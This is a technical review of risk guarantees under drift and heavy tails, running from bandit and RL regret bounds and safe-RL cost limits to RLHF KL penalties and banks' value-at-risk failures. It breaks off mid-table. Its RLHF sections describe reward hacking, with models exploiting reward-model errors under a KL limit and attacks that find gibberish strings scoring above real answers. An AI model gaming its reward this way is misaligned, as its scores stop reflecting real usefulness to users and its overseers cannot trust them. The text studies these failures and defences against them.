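Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much regret a variation budget makes unavoidable. Take two options, a million rounds and a budget of 1. Divide the run into 100 batches of 10,000 rounds, and at the start of each batch pick one option at random to have a mean 0.01 higher than the other's. The changes add up to at most 1. But a gap of 0.01 is about the size of the random error in an average of 10,000 rewards, so no algorithm can reliably find the better option before the next batch begins. It loses about 100 per batch and 10,000 over the run, compared with about 1,000 for the worst fixed environment. (These figures ignore constants.)

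In general, the lowest achievable worst-case regret with K options is of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a factor logarithmic in K. If V grows in proportion to T, so does regret. The cube root arises for the same reason as in the failure-rate example, where eight times the drift doubled the error.

Besbes and colleagues reach this rate by restarting Exp3, an algorithm that chooses options at random, favouring those that have given high rewards. The time between restarts is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), so the designer has to know the budget V. In simulations with V fixed at 3 and up to 40,000 rounds, regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

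Algorithms tuned for a known number of changes can do better, with regret of order √T, if that number stays fixed as T grows. But Besbes and colleagues note that the regret of these algorithms can become linear in T when the number of changes grows with T. An algorithm designed for a few large changes may therefore give little protection against continual small ones.

### When forgetting misleads a planner

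In reinforcement learning, forgetting can fail even when there are few changes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) construct an example with two states and two actions in each. One action switches the agent to the other state, one leaves it where it is, and the two actions swap roles every 1,000 steps.

An unlucky agent may nearly always choose the action that currently does nothing. In Cheung and colleagues' construction, it crosses between the states only twice in 4,000 steps, both times just after a swap. The agent would estimate from its records that one action in each state crosses about once in 1,000 attempts and the other never does, even though the right action would always have crossed in a single step.

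Optimistic algorithms normally guard against such errors by planning with the most favourable model in their confidence region. Here the data mix several environments and the mixture resembles none of them, so every model in the region is wrong. With a window of W steps, the crossing takes at least on the order of √(W/ln W) steps even under the most favourable model.

When the environment changes, the tightest valid confidence region for transitions can lead to much worse decisions, even though a tighter one is usually better in a stationary problem. Cheung and colleagues therefore widen the region by an extra amount, so that it again includes models in which movement between states is easy. Their algorithm's regret grows as T^(3/4), and a second algorithm achieves the same rate without knowing the variation budgets.

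### Detecting change without a budget

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents a method called MASTER. It randomly schedules copies of an algorithm designed for a fixed environment to run for different lengths of time, and always follows the shortest copy scheduled at that moment. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and long copies to detect small ones. MASTER restarts if a copy's rewards are much higher than the algorithm's optimistic estimates of the best reward, or if recent rewards are much lower than those estimates.

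In most settings, its regret has the best possible order, the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where L is the number of stationary periods. It achieves this without being given L or V. This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines, because the guarantee is √T, not ln T, even when the environment never changes.

The constants are a serious problem. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated when the two tests could trigger. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1, but by their formulas the thresholds are at least 15 and 5 in a run of a million steps. Both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, and for the simplest two-option bandit they need at least 143 billion. Regret over T steps cannot exceed T, but the regret bound is larger than T until T is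 above 4 × 10¹⁴.

In shorter runs, MASTER therefore behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' simulations of bandits with occasional switches, algorithms with a dedicated change detector consistently outperformed MASTER. *DAL* (2025) generalizes this approach by attaching a change detector to any stationary bandit algorithm, again without prior knowledge of the changes. Its guarantees cover environments that stay fixed between switches, not those that drift steadily.

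### Testing a new policy against a forecast

Low regret over a long run does not ensure that any particular update is safe. SPIN, a method from Chandak and colleagues, aims to guarantee with at least 95% probability that a new policy will perform no worse than an existing safe one in a specified future episode.

1. Use part of the past data to search for a promising new policy, and keep the rest for the safety test.
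2. Estimate how each policy would have performed in every past episode, by giving more weight to episodes whose actions that policy would have been likely to choose.
3. Fit a smooth trend to these estimates, using a fixed set of waves, and extend it to the future episode.
4. Flip the signs of the fitting errors at random to create many artificial histories. The spread of their forecasts gives a confidence interval.
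5. Deploy the new policy only if its lower limit is above the existing policy's upper limit.

The forecast assumes that performance follows a combination of the chosen waves, with independent noise around it. This assumption excludes sudden jumps, correlated noise and changes caused by the agent itself. The stated coverage is guaranteed only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. The reweighted estimates in step 2 can also be heavy-tailed, even when the rewards are bounded.

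Chandak and colleagues considered limiting how much the environment can change instead, but small changes can add up over a long episode. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, and the transition probabilities shift by 0.001 per episode. By their formula, a policy's total reward could change by up to 9.9 per episode. Totals lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the formula allows a change across almost the whole range.

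SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests change with the season. The table shows how often each method violated the safety requirement, averaged over many settings of the algorithm. The target was a violation rate of at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
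| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test, which assumes no change, does worst when change is slow, because the margins stay narrow and the algorithm deploys policies that are about to become worse. Faster change makes the performance estimates noisier, which widens the margins, so the algorithm more often keeps the existing policy. SPIN also stayed near its target in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the smooth-trend assumption can fail. But when the recommender system was stationary, SPIN improved on the safe policy by 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test.

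Another approach guards against the worst change up to a limited size, without predicting which change will occur. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vaccine that developers first test on young, healthy people and later want to give to the elderly. Their lower confidence bound is the worst performance in any environment within a certain distance of the logged data, which the user must choose. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A larger distance gives a safer but less informative bound.

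*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most methods fix explicit safety limits, such as a set of forbidden states, at design time and assume that these limits remain valid after deployment. According to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), methods that do adapt often focus on reward and neglect safety during the transition. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes violations in this period to environments that change faster than the agent can adapt. For example, if an agent needs 500 steps to adjust and has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden state at each step, every change causes five violations on average, however safe the agent is before and after.

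### When the system causes the change

All the regret bounds above assume that the learner's actions don't cause the environment to change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that receives a daily reward of 8 for walking to its task or 10 for running. Running wears out its motors, which reduces the later rewards for both walking and running.

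Suppose each day of running cuts all the robot's later rewards by 1%. Running still pays 25% more than walking on any day, so a method that models the decline as having outside causes will choose it every day. From the 48th day, the robot's total reward is lower than if it had always walked. After a year, the total is about 970 instead of 2,920. Yet its dynamic regret is zero if the benchmark is the best option on each day, given the state of the motors.

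Past data can also mislead a forecaster. If the robot mostly ran, the estimated reward from walking has declined too, and extending that trend would wrongly predict that walking will keep getting worse. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues therefore estimate what a policy would have earned in each past episode, and what it would have earned in the next one if the robot had been following it. Their method, OPEN, allows the environment to change but assumes that the way it responds to the robot stays fixed. It also assumes that a policy's past performance contains enough information to predict how its performance will change. A kind of wear that first appears after years of use would violate both assumptions.

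### Correcting the error rate as it happens

Online conformal methods need no forecast or limit on change, because they adjust their ranges after every outcome. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the user chooses a target miss rate α, say 10%. The method keeps a working rate αₜ and makes each range wide enough to have covered a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors. It then updates the working rate:

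αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.001.

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ₊₁) / (γT),

where the second term in the brackets is the working rate after the last case. If the working rate falls below 0, the method gives an infinite range, which cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method gives an empty range, which always misses. The working rate therefore stays roughly between 0 and 1, and the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. Over 10,000 cases that start with a working rate of 10%, the actual miss rate must be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%.

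This holds for any sequence of data, including heavy-tailed, strongly dependent and drifting ones. By comparison, the fixed cutoffs that Zhai and colleagues studied could miss their target by several points even with a million stationary cases.

The guarantee covers only the average over time. A method that repeatedly gave nine infinite ranges and then an empty one would also miss exactly 10% of the time. More realistically, misses can cluster at the start of a crisis. For example, during 400 calm cases without a miss, the working rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 and the ranges narrow. If each error is then larger than all the earlier ones, the method misses 56 times in a row before its range becomes infinite. A larger step size shortens such a run but makes the ranges less stable. A correct long-run rate therefore offers little protection if the harm comes from several failures close together.

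### Long memory or a change of regime?

When losses drift up and down, an evaluator has to decide whether the environment is changing or the losses are stationary with long memory. Diebold and Inoue showed in 2001 that the two are easy to confuse when regime changes are rare relative to the length of the record.

Suppose each loss is the sum of independent noise with variance 1 and a level of either 0.1 or −0.1, and the level switches once every 2,000 episodes on average. This series has short memory, so doubling the length of a very long block roughly doubles the variance of its sum. But between block lengths of 200 and 3,200, each doubling multiplies the variance by 2.7 to 3.2, which corresponds to an H of about 0.7 to 0.85. The factor approaches two only for blocks of more than about 10,000 episodes, and a record of 20,000 episodes contains too few blocks of that length for the evaluator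 to detect this.

The right response depends on which explanation is true. If the level has switched, the evaluator should find the latest switch and discard everything before it. With 2,000 episodes since then, the 95% margin on the current level is about ±0.04. If the series is stationary with long memory, the old data still help estimate the long-run mean, so the evaluator should keep all 20,000 episodes and report a margin of about ±0.10, assuming H is 0.8. An evaluator who mistook a slow swing for a switch would discard the first 18,000 episodes and report ±0.04, when the correct margin on the long-run mean from the remaining 2,000 is ±0.15.

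The opposite mistake is to average over old regimes that will not return. The wider long-memory margin covers swings like those in the past data, but not a switch to a level the system has never reached. Change detectors that assume independent data between switches can mistake the slow swings of a long-memory series for real changes. Records of other events, such as software releases or the arrival of new users, are more useful. If shifts in the level of losses coincide with these events, the evaluator has a reason to discard the older data.

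## Do safety limits imposed during training control the worst outcomes?

Developers can build a safety limit into training as well as measuring risk afterwards. One common limit caps an agent's expected cost. Another keeps the trained model statistically close to a reference model whose behaviour is known. Both limit an average, which can stay small while rare outcomes become much worse.

### Caps on expected cost

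Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost to limit. If R and C are an episode's total reward and total cost, the agent looks for the policy that

maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Many algorithms do this by maximising E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), and they raise the penalty λ while the average cost is above the budget. Two policies with the same average cost incur the same penalty, however unevenly that cost falls across episodes.

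*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which the average cost per episode must not exceed 25. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of ten others averages 10, so it passes. But the average over its worst tenth of episodes (the 10% CVaR) is 100, four times the limit, and the policy could still have passed with a CVaR of up to 250, ten times the limit.

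Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards. They then ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, depending on the algorithm and the task. The table gives the results for the one task on which they tested all five algorithms, again with a budget of 25.

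| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average cost, so the experiment mainly shows that the algorithms failed to meet that limit. Only CPO met it, and it earned little reward. CPO is also the clearest example of bad episodes occurring despite an acceptable average, since the worst tenth of its episodes accounted for 73% of its total cost.

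This does not require heavy tails. An episode's total cost has a maximum, because an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and each step's cost counts a few kinds of violation. The estimates are rough, because each figure for the worst tenth of episodes averages ten episodes per run and most results come from three training runs.

### When tighter limits work

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four stricter kinds of constraint in navigation with many hazards. The first steered the agent away from states in which it was likely to violate the limit. The second let it observe how much of its budget remained. The third based the penalty on the worst recent episodes, and the fourth based it on a prediction of the worst costs that could follow each action. On the task in the table, none of the policies they evaluated brought the worst tenth within budget. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards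 zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130.

The results were much better in locomotion, where the cost counts the steps on which a simulated robot exceeds a speed limit. An algorithm that penalised predicted worst-case costs kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run on three of four tasks. On two of those tasks, training SAC-Lagrangian to a lower average cost (5 or 10 instead of 25) also worked, although each setting was tried only once.

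The paper's explanation is that a policy can control its worst episodes without giving up reward only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In one locomotion task, all 200 test episodes were safe and most earned a high reward. In a navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those earned a high reward. The hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that penalizing danger also discourages the task. The paper describes this as an association, not a proven cause, because every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation.

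Even a policy that keeps most episodes safe can have very high costs in the rest. With two hazards on the map, one policy stayed within its cost budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 116. Four of those ten were within budget, so the six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177.

### Limits on the cost of each decision

A designer can instead limit the realised cost, which is what a single decision actually costs. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses a dose between zero and a maximum. A larger dose increases the benefit, the expected harm and the unpredictability of the harm. The learner must keep each realised cost below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough that

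g · (c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the expected cost at full strength, and κ describes the spread of light-tailed noise. The learner does not know c, so it uses a cautious estimate that falls as data arrive. In the experiments, this method exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds.

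The square root in the condition is valid only if the noise has light tails. If δ is one in a million, the condition leaves room for noise of 5.3κ. Suppose the designer sets κ to the standard deviation, but the noise follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. At the largest dose that the condition allows, the cost then exceeds the threshold about once in 700 rounds, or about 1,400 times as often as intended. If the designer knew only the variance, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality would require room for 1,000 standard deviations, which would rule out almost every dose. Robust estimators cannot remove the need for such a wide margin, because they improve the estimate of an average, while the limit here applies to a single outcome.

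A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still concern only an average. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with high probability, every policy their agent tries while learning meets a limit on expected cost. The probability refers to the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Their proof assumes bounded costs and normally distributed noise.

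### Learning the cost from people's judgements

Designers often cannot write down a cost function, so they learn one from people who compare pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's behaviour). They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns the two trajectories costs C₁ and C₂ and sets the probability that people judge trajectory 1 safer than trajectory 2 at 1/(1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)).

A model can rank trajectories correctly and still get their average cost badly wrong. If five trajectories have true costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, and the model assigns them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it ranks them all correctly. But it estimates the average as 3 when the true average is 20, so an agent trained to keep the average below 10 would appear safe.

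*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that this happens in practice because Bradley-Terry models tend to produce symmetric cost distributions, while true costs are often heavy-tailed. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards. In three navigation tasks with true cost limits of 20, 35 and 40, agents trained on a Bradley-Terry model had average costs of 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8.

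The proposed repair is to train the model to assign unsafe trajectories costs well above the safety threshold instead of just over it. Average costs in the three tasks fell to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the right tail of the learned costs heavier, but not that it makes the tail correct. The safety labels record whether a trajectory was unsafe, not how much harm it did, so the designer has to choose how far above the threshold to set the costs. In their tests, setting them too far above it made the agent overcautious.

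### Importance weights

Before running a new policy, a developer may want to estimate its cost from episodes recorded under the old one. Off-policy evaluation does this by multiplying each episode's cost by an importance weight and averaging the results. The weight is the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old. This average is correct in expectation if the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take, but the weights can be heavy-tailed even when the costs are not.

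In an episode of several steps, the weight is the product of one factor per step. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that if the old policy gives each action a probability only slightly above 10%, the weight for ten steps can reach about ten billion. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 episodes would then be about 120 million, although the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1.

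When actions are continuous, the weights may have no upper bound. Suppose both policies draw actions from normal distributions with mean zero, and the standard deviation is 1 under the old policy and s > 1 under the new one.

1. The weight of an action x is proportional to exp(x²(1 − 1/s²)/2), so it grows very fast for unusual actions.
2. Under the old policy, the chance of an action beyond x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2).
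3. The chance of a weight above w therefore falls roughly as a power of w, with tail index s²/(s² − 1).

The weights have power-law tails even though both policies are normal. Their index is 3.3 if the new policy's standard deviation is 20% larger. If it is 50% larger, the index is 1.8 and the weights have infinite variance. Long episodes are a problem even when the variance is finite. With a 20% increase at each of 100 independent steps, the average squared weight is about 47,000. By the usual approximation, a million recorded episodes provide about as much information as 21 episodes run under the new policy.

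Most samples miss the very large weights, just as they miss rare large losses, so the estimated cost is usually too low. The standard error bars rely on a variance estimated from the same weights, so *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) rejects them and uses a Chebyshev-type bound, which requires the weights to have finite variance. Newer estimators limit the influence of large weights, much as Catoni's estimator does for large losses. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) obtains an error that grows only as √ln(1/δ) if the weighted costs have a finite second moment. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) needs only a bounded moment of order 1 + ε.

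Training algorithms use the same weights when they improve a policy with data from its predecessor. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common, limits the weights' effect by clipping each one to a fixed interval, such as 0.8 to 1.2. In *Ordered Policy Optimization*, Cho and Xu (2026) argue that whether the weights fall inside this interval is the wrong test of reliability. In their control example, most weights fall outside it, yet the estimate is reliable because the tail is light. Conversely, an update can move the policy very far while all the sampled weights stay inside the interval. Cho and Xu instead propose sorting the weights in each batch and restraining the most extreme ones.

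### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to score highly on it. Since the reward model makes mistakes, the developer also penalises distance from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

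KL(P‖Q) = the average, over answers drawn from P, of ln(P(answer)/Q(answer)),

where P is the trained model and Q is the reference. The hope is that a model close to the reference will produce the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that limiting a model's KL divergence from a reference model can fail completely as a safeguard. They write the measured reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus an error. If the measured reward has a finite mean and is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, they can construct a model whose average measured reward is above that level and whose KL divergence is below that limit.

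1. Pick a high reward t, and let q be the chance that the reference model's answer scores above it.
2. Raise that chance to p = c/t, for some fixed c, by scaling up all the answers above t equally. Scale down the rest to compensate.
3. The answers above t now add at least p × t = c to the average reward.
4. The KL divergence is p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The second term is negative, so for large t the total is at most (c/t) · ln(1/q).
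5. Under a heavy tail, q falls more slowly than any exponential, so ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more. Since c was arbitrary, the gain has no limit.

For example, suppose rewards follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and the variance is finite. The table shows what happens when the new model raises the chance of a reward above t to 1/√t.

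| Threshold t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new model | New average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 16 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 | 151 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,501 | 0.034 |

In the last row, 999 in 1,000 answers are unchanged, but the average reward has risen a thousandfold. If true usefulness is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that the model can be no more useful than the reference despite an enormous score, which need not be a disaster.

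By the same arithmetic, a KL limit controls rare harms only weakly, whether or not the reward is heavy-tailed. If the reference model gives a particular harmful answer once in a trillion responses, a KL limit of 0.01 allows the new model to give it about once in 1,900 responses.

### When the KL limit works

When rewards have light tails, a small KL divergence from the reference model allows only a small rise in average reward. If rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², the average can rise by at most σ√(2 · KL), by a standard argument using the moment generating function. With σ = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the increase is at most about 0.14.

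A limit on the score does not by itself ensure that the model improves. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true usefulness without limit if usefulness is unbounded and if usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. A variant of one of their examples shows why independence matters. Suppose usefulness follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores answers exactly, except that it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers with a usefulness between −1 and 1. Nearly all the answers with extremely high scores then come from the noisy group, whose usefulness never exceeds 1.

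They suspect that such dependence explains why models in earlier experiments became less useful when trained too hard against a reward model, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous.

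A direct search for high-scoring strings supplemented the random samples, which rarely reach the far tail. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13.35. This is the opposite of the Pareto example, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a light-tailed score does not strictly imply a light-tailed error.

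Later attacks have found much larger errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a language model to find meaningless token sequences that score well on the reward model ranked first on a leading benchmark. In its two versions of the attack, 97.6% and 100% of the sequences outscored reference answers written by GPT-5. This shows that the reward model makes gross errors, but not that its errors are heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense, because that also depends on how often the reference model would produce such sequences.

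Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find the models that the theorem describes. In the last row of the table, the reference model would produce a high-scoring answer once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so ordinary sampling would never find one, though a deliberate search might. Developers also don't know the exact divergence. They estimate the penalty from a limited number of sampled answers and then clip it, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that both steps add error. About 90% of the time, a sample of 100 answers from the new model in the last row would contain no high-scoring answer, and so would give no sign of the shift.

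### Penalising large changes in probability

Capping the reward is the simplest fix, since a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap introduces other errors when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both exceed the cap, so training gives it no incentive to treat them differently.

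*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, which supplied generalisation bounds earlier, proposes replacing KL with the Rényi divergence of some order α above 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln(the average of (P/Q)^α over answers drawn from Q).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the average squared importance weight, so it depends mostly on the few answers whose probability has grown enormously. In the three rows of the Pareto table, it is 9.2, 18.4 and 27.6, rising as the KL divergence falls.

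Order 2 works for that example because limiting D₂ also limits the change in average reward. That change equals the average, under the reference, of (weight − 1) × (reward − mean reward). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most σ√(exp(D₂) − 1), where σ is now the standard deviation of the reward. With a limit of 0.01 on D₂, the average Pareto reward can rise by at most 0.09. The probability of the harmful answer can rise from one in a trillion to at most about one in ten million, instead of one in 1,900.

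Heavier tails require a higher order. By the same reasoning, rewards with tail index a need an order above a/(a − 1), which is 3 for an index of 1.5. The paper proves its guarantee only for sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails are lighter than any power law, so the Pareto case rests on the argument above.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged, sample n answers and return the one with the highest reward. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. With n = 16, the KL divergence can be as high as 1.8, yet the one-in-a-trillion answer appears at most 16 times in a trillion. Comparing KL divergences is therefore a poor way to judge which method better controls rare harms.

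The paper's experiments trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards raised to powers of up to 10 to make them heavy-tailed. A stronger reward model, never used in training, judged the results. Under the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the judge's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. The same contrast appeared when the extreme rewards came from the gibberish attack.

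The judge was a reward model, so these results do not show that people would prefer the answers. Every penalty also had the same coefficient. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall rather than from Rényi divergence's particular sensitivity to extremes.

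## What did financial risk management learn when its bounds failed?

Banks encountered heavy tails and dependence long before AI developers did. They began using value at risk (VaR) to measure trading risk in the early 1990s, and supervisors have compared banks' VaR figures with their daily results since the late 1990s. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred.

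### How banks compute and test VaR

The most common method, historical simulation, has three steps.

1. The bank collects daily changes in prices, interest rates and exchange rates over a past window.
2. It applies each past day's changes to the positions it holds now, to find what today's portfolio would have lost on that day.
3. It sorts these losses and picks the level that only 1% of them exceed.

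With a window of 750 trading days, or about three years, the VaR is roughly the eighth largest loss. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks, three of which used this method in its standard form. The banks' windows ranged from one to five years. The main alternative, the variance-covariance method, assumes that returns are normally distributed and calculates the VaR from their variances and correlations.

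Supervisors test a bank's VaR by counting the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded the VaR. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sorts the results into three zones in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Up to four exceedances are green. Five to nine are yellow, and the supervisor may raise the bank's capital requirement. Ten or more are red, and the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong. If the VaR is correct and the days are independent, the chances of green, yellow and red are 89.2%, 10.8% and 0.03%.

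With so few days, the test often passes a bad model. The Basel Committee calculated that if supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceedances, they would still accept a model with a true exceedance rate of 3% in 37.5% of tests. The Committee also said that the test's primary assumption is that each day's result is independent of the others. Suppose a bank's losses never exceed its VaR in nine years out of ten, and exceed it on 10% of days in the tenth. The long-run rate is exactly 1%, but the bank can get nine green results in a row and then have about 25 exceedances in a single year.

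### The failures of 1998 and 2007

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) used borrowed money to bet that unusual gaps between the prices of related assets would close. It collapsed in 1998 with a loss of 4.6 billion dollars, according to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2026). In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb recalls hearing two of its partners excuse the loss as a "10 sigma" event, meaning that it lay ten standard deviations from the mean.

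Taleb replies, using Bayes' rule, that a loss of so many standard deviations is evidence that the model used to calculate them was wrong. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is about 1 in 4,800. An observer who gave odds of a billion to one that losses were normally distributed, rather than t-distributed, should therefore give odds of more than 20 billion to one against it after seeing the loss.

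In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, reported "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of the bank's funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Commentators described such a move as a once-in-100,000-years event, but Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that under a normal distribution it would happen on one day in about 10¹³⁵ years. Under the same distribution, even a loss of eight standard deviations would probably not have occurred once since the Big Bang.

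Heavier tails make a practical difference if they follow a power law, although Dowd and colleagues say in a footnote that they would not. Under the same t distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss happens about once in 300 years of trading. Two in a row would happen only about once in 20 million years if the days were independent, so heavy tails alone cannot explain a run of them, but an out-of-date standard deviation can. If volatility had risen fivefold since the bank measured it, a loss of 25 reported standard deviations would be only five current ones, which the t distribution produces about once in two and a half years. If volatility had risen even further, several such days in a row would not be surprising.

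In O'Brien and Szerszen's data, drawn from five banks' own records, losses almost never exceeded VaR before June 2007. During the crisis that followed, they exceeded it on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. Yet from the early 2000s through the crisis, the overall exceedance rate was statistically consistent with 1% at four of the five banks, so an analyst who only counted exceedances over the full period would have passed those four.

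The same pattern had appeared a decade earlier. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. On average, losses exceeded VaR on fewer than 0.5% of days, less than half the target rate. But almost all of these losses came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and they were large. At two banks, the average excess over VaR was about as big as the average VaR, and at another it was more than three times the average VaR.

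### A test for clusters

Berkowitz and O'Brien used Christoffersen's 1998 test, which compares how well two models explain the record: one in which the chance of an exceedance is the same every day, and one in which it depends on whether there was an exceedance the day before. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second model's likelihood to the first's. If exceedances are independent, it rises above 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples.

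Suppose a record of 1,000 days contains ten exceedances, exactly the target number, and two of them come the day after another exceedance. The exceedance rate is then 20% on days that follow an exceedance and 0.8% on other days. This gives a statistic of about 9.0, so the test rejects independence. The test also rejected independence for two of the six banks.

The test compares each day only with the day before. If all ten exceedances fell in a single quarter, but never on consecutive days, the statistic would be about 0.2 and the bank would pass. O'Brien and Szerszen also used a test based on the number of days between exceedances, which can detect looser clusters.

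### Why the limits failed

Heavy tails matter most at extreme loss levels. Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, tested three methods on 500 random portfolios of US stocks. The table shows the average number of exceedances in 1,000 days.

| VaR level | Expected | Variance-covariance method | Historical simulation | Fitted power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
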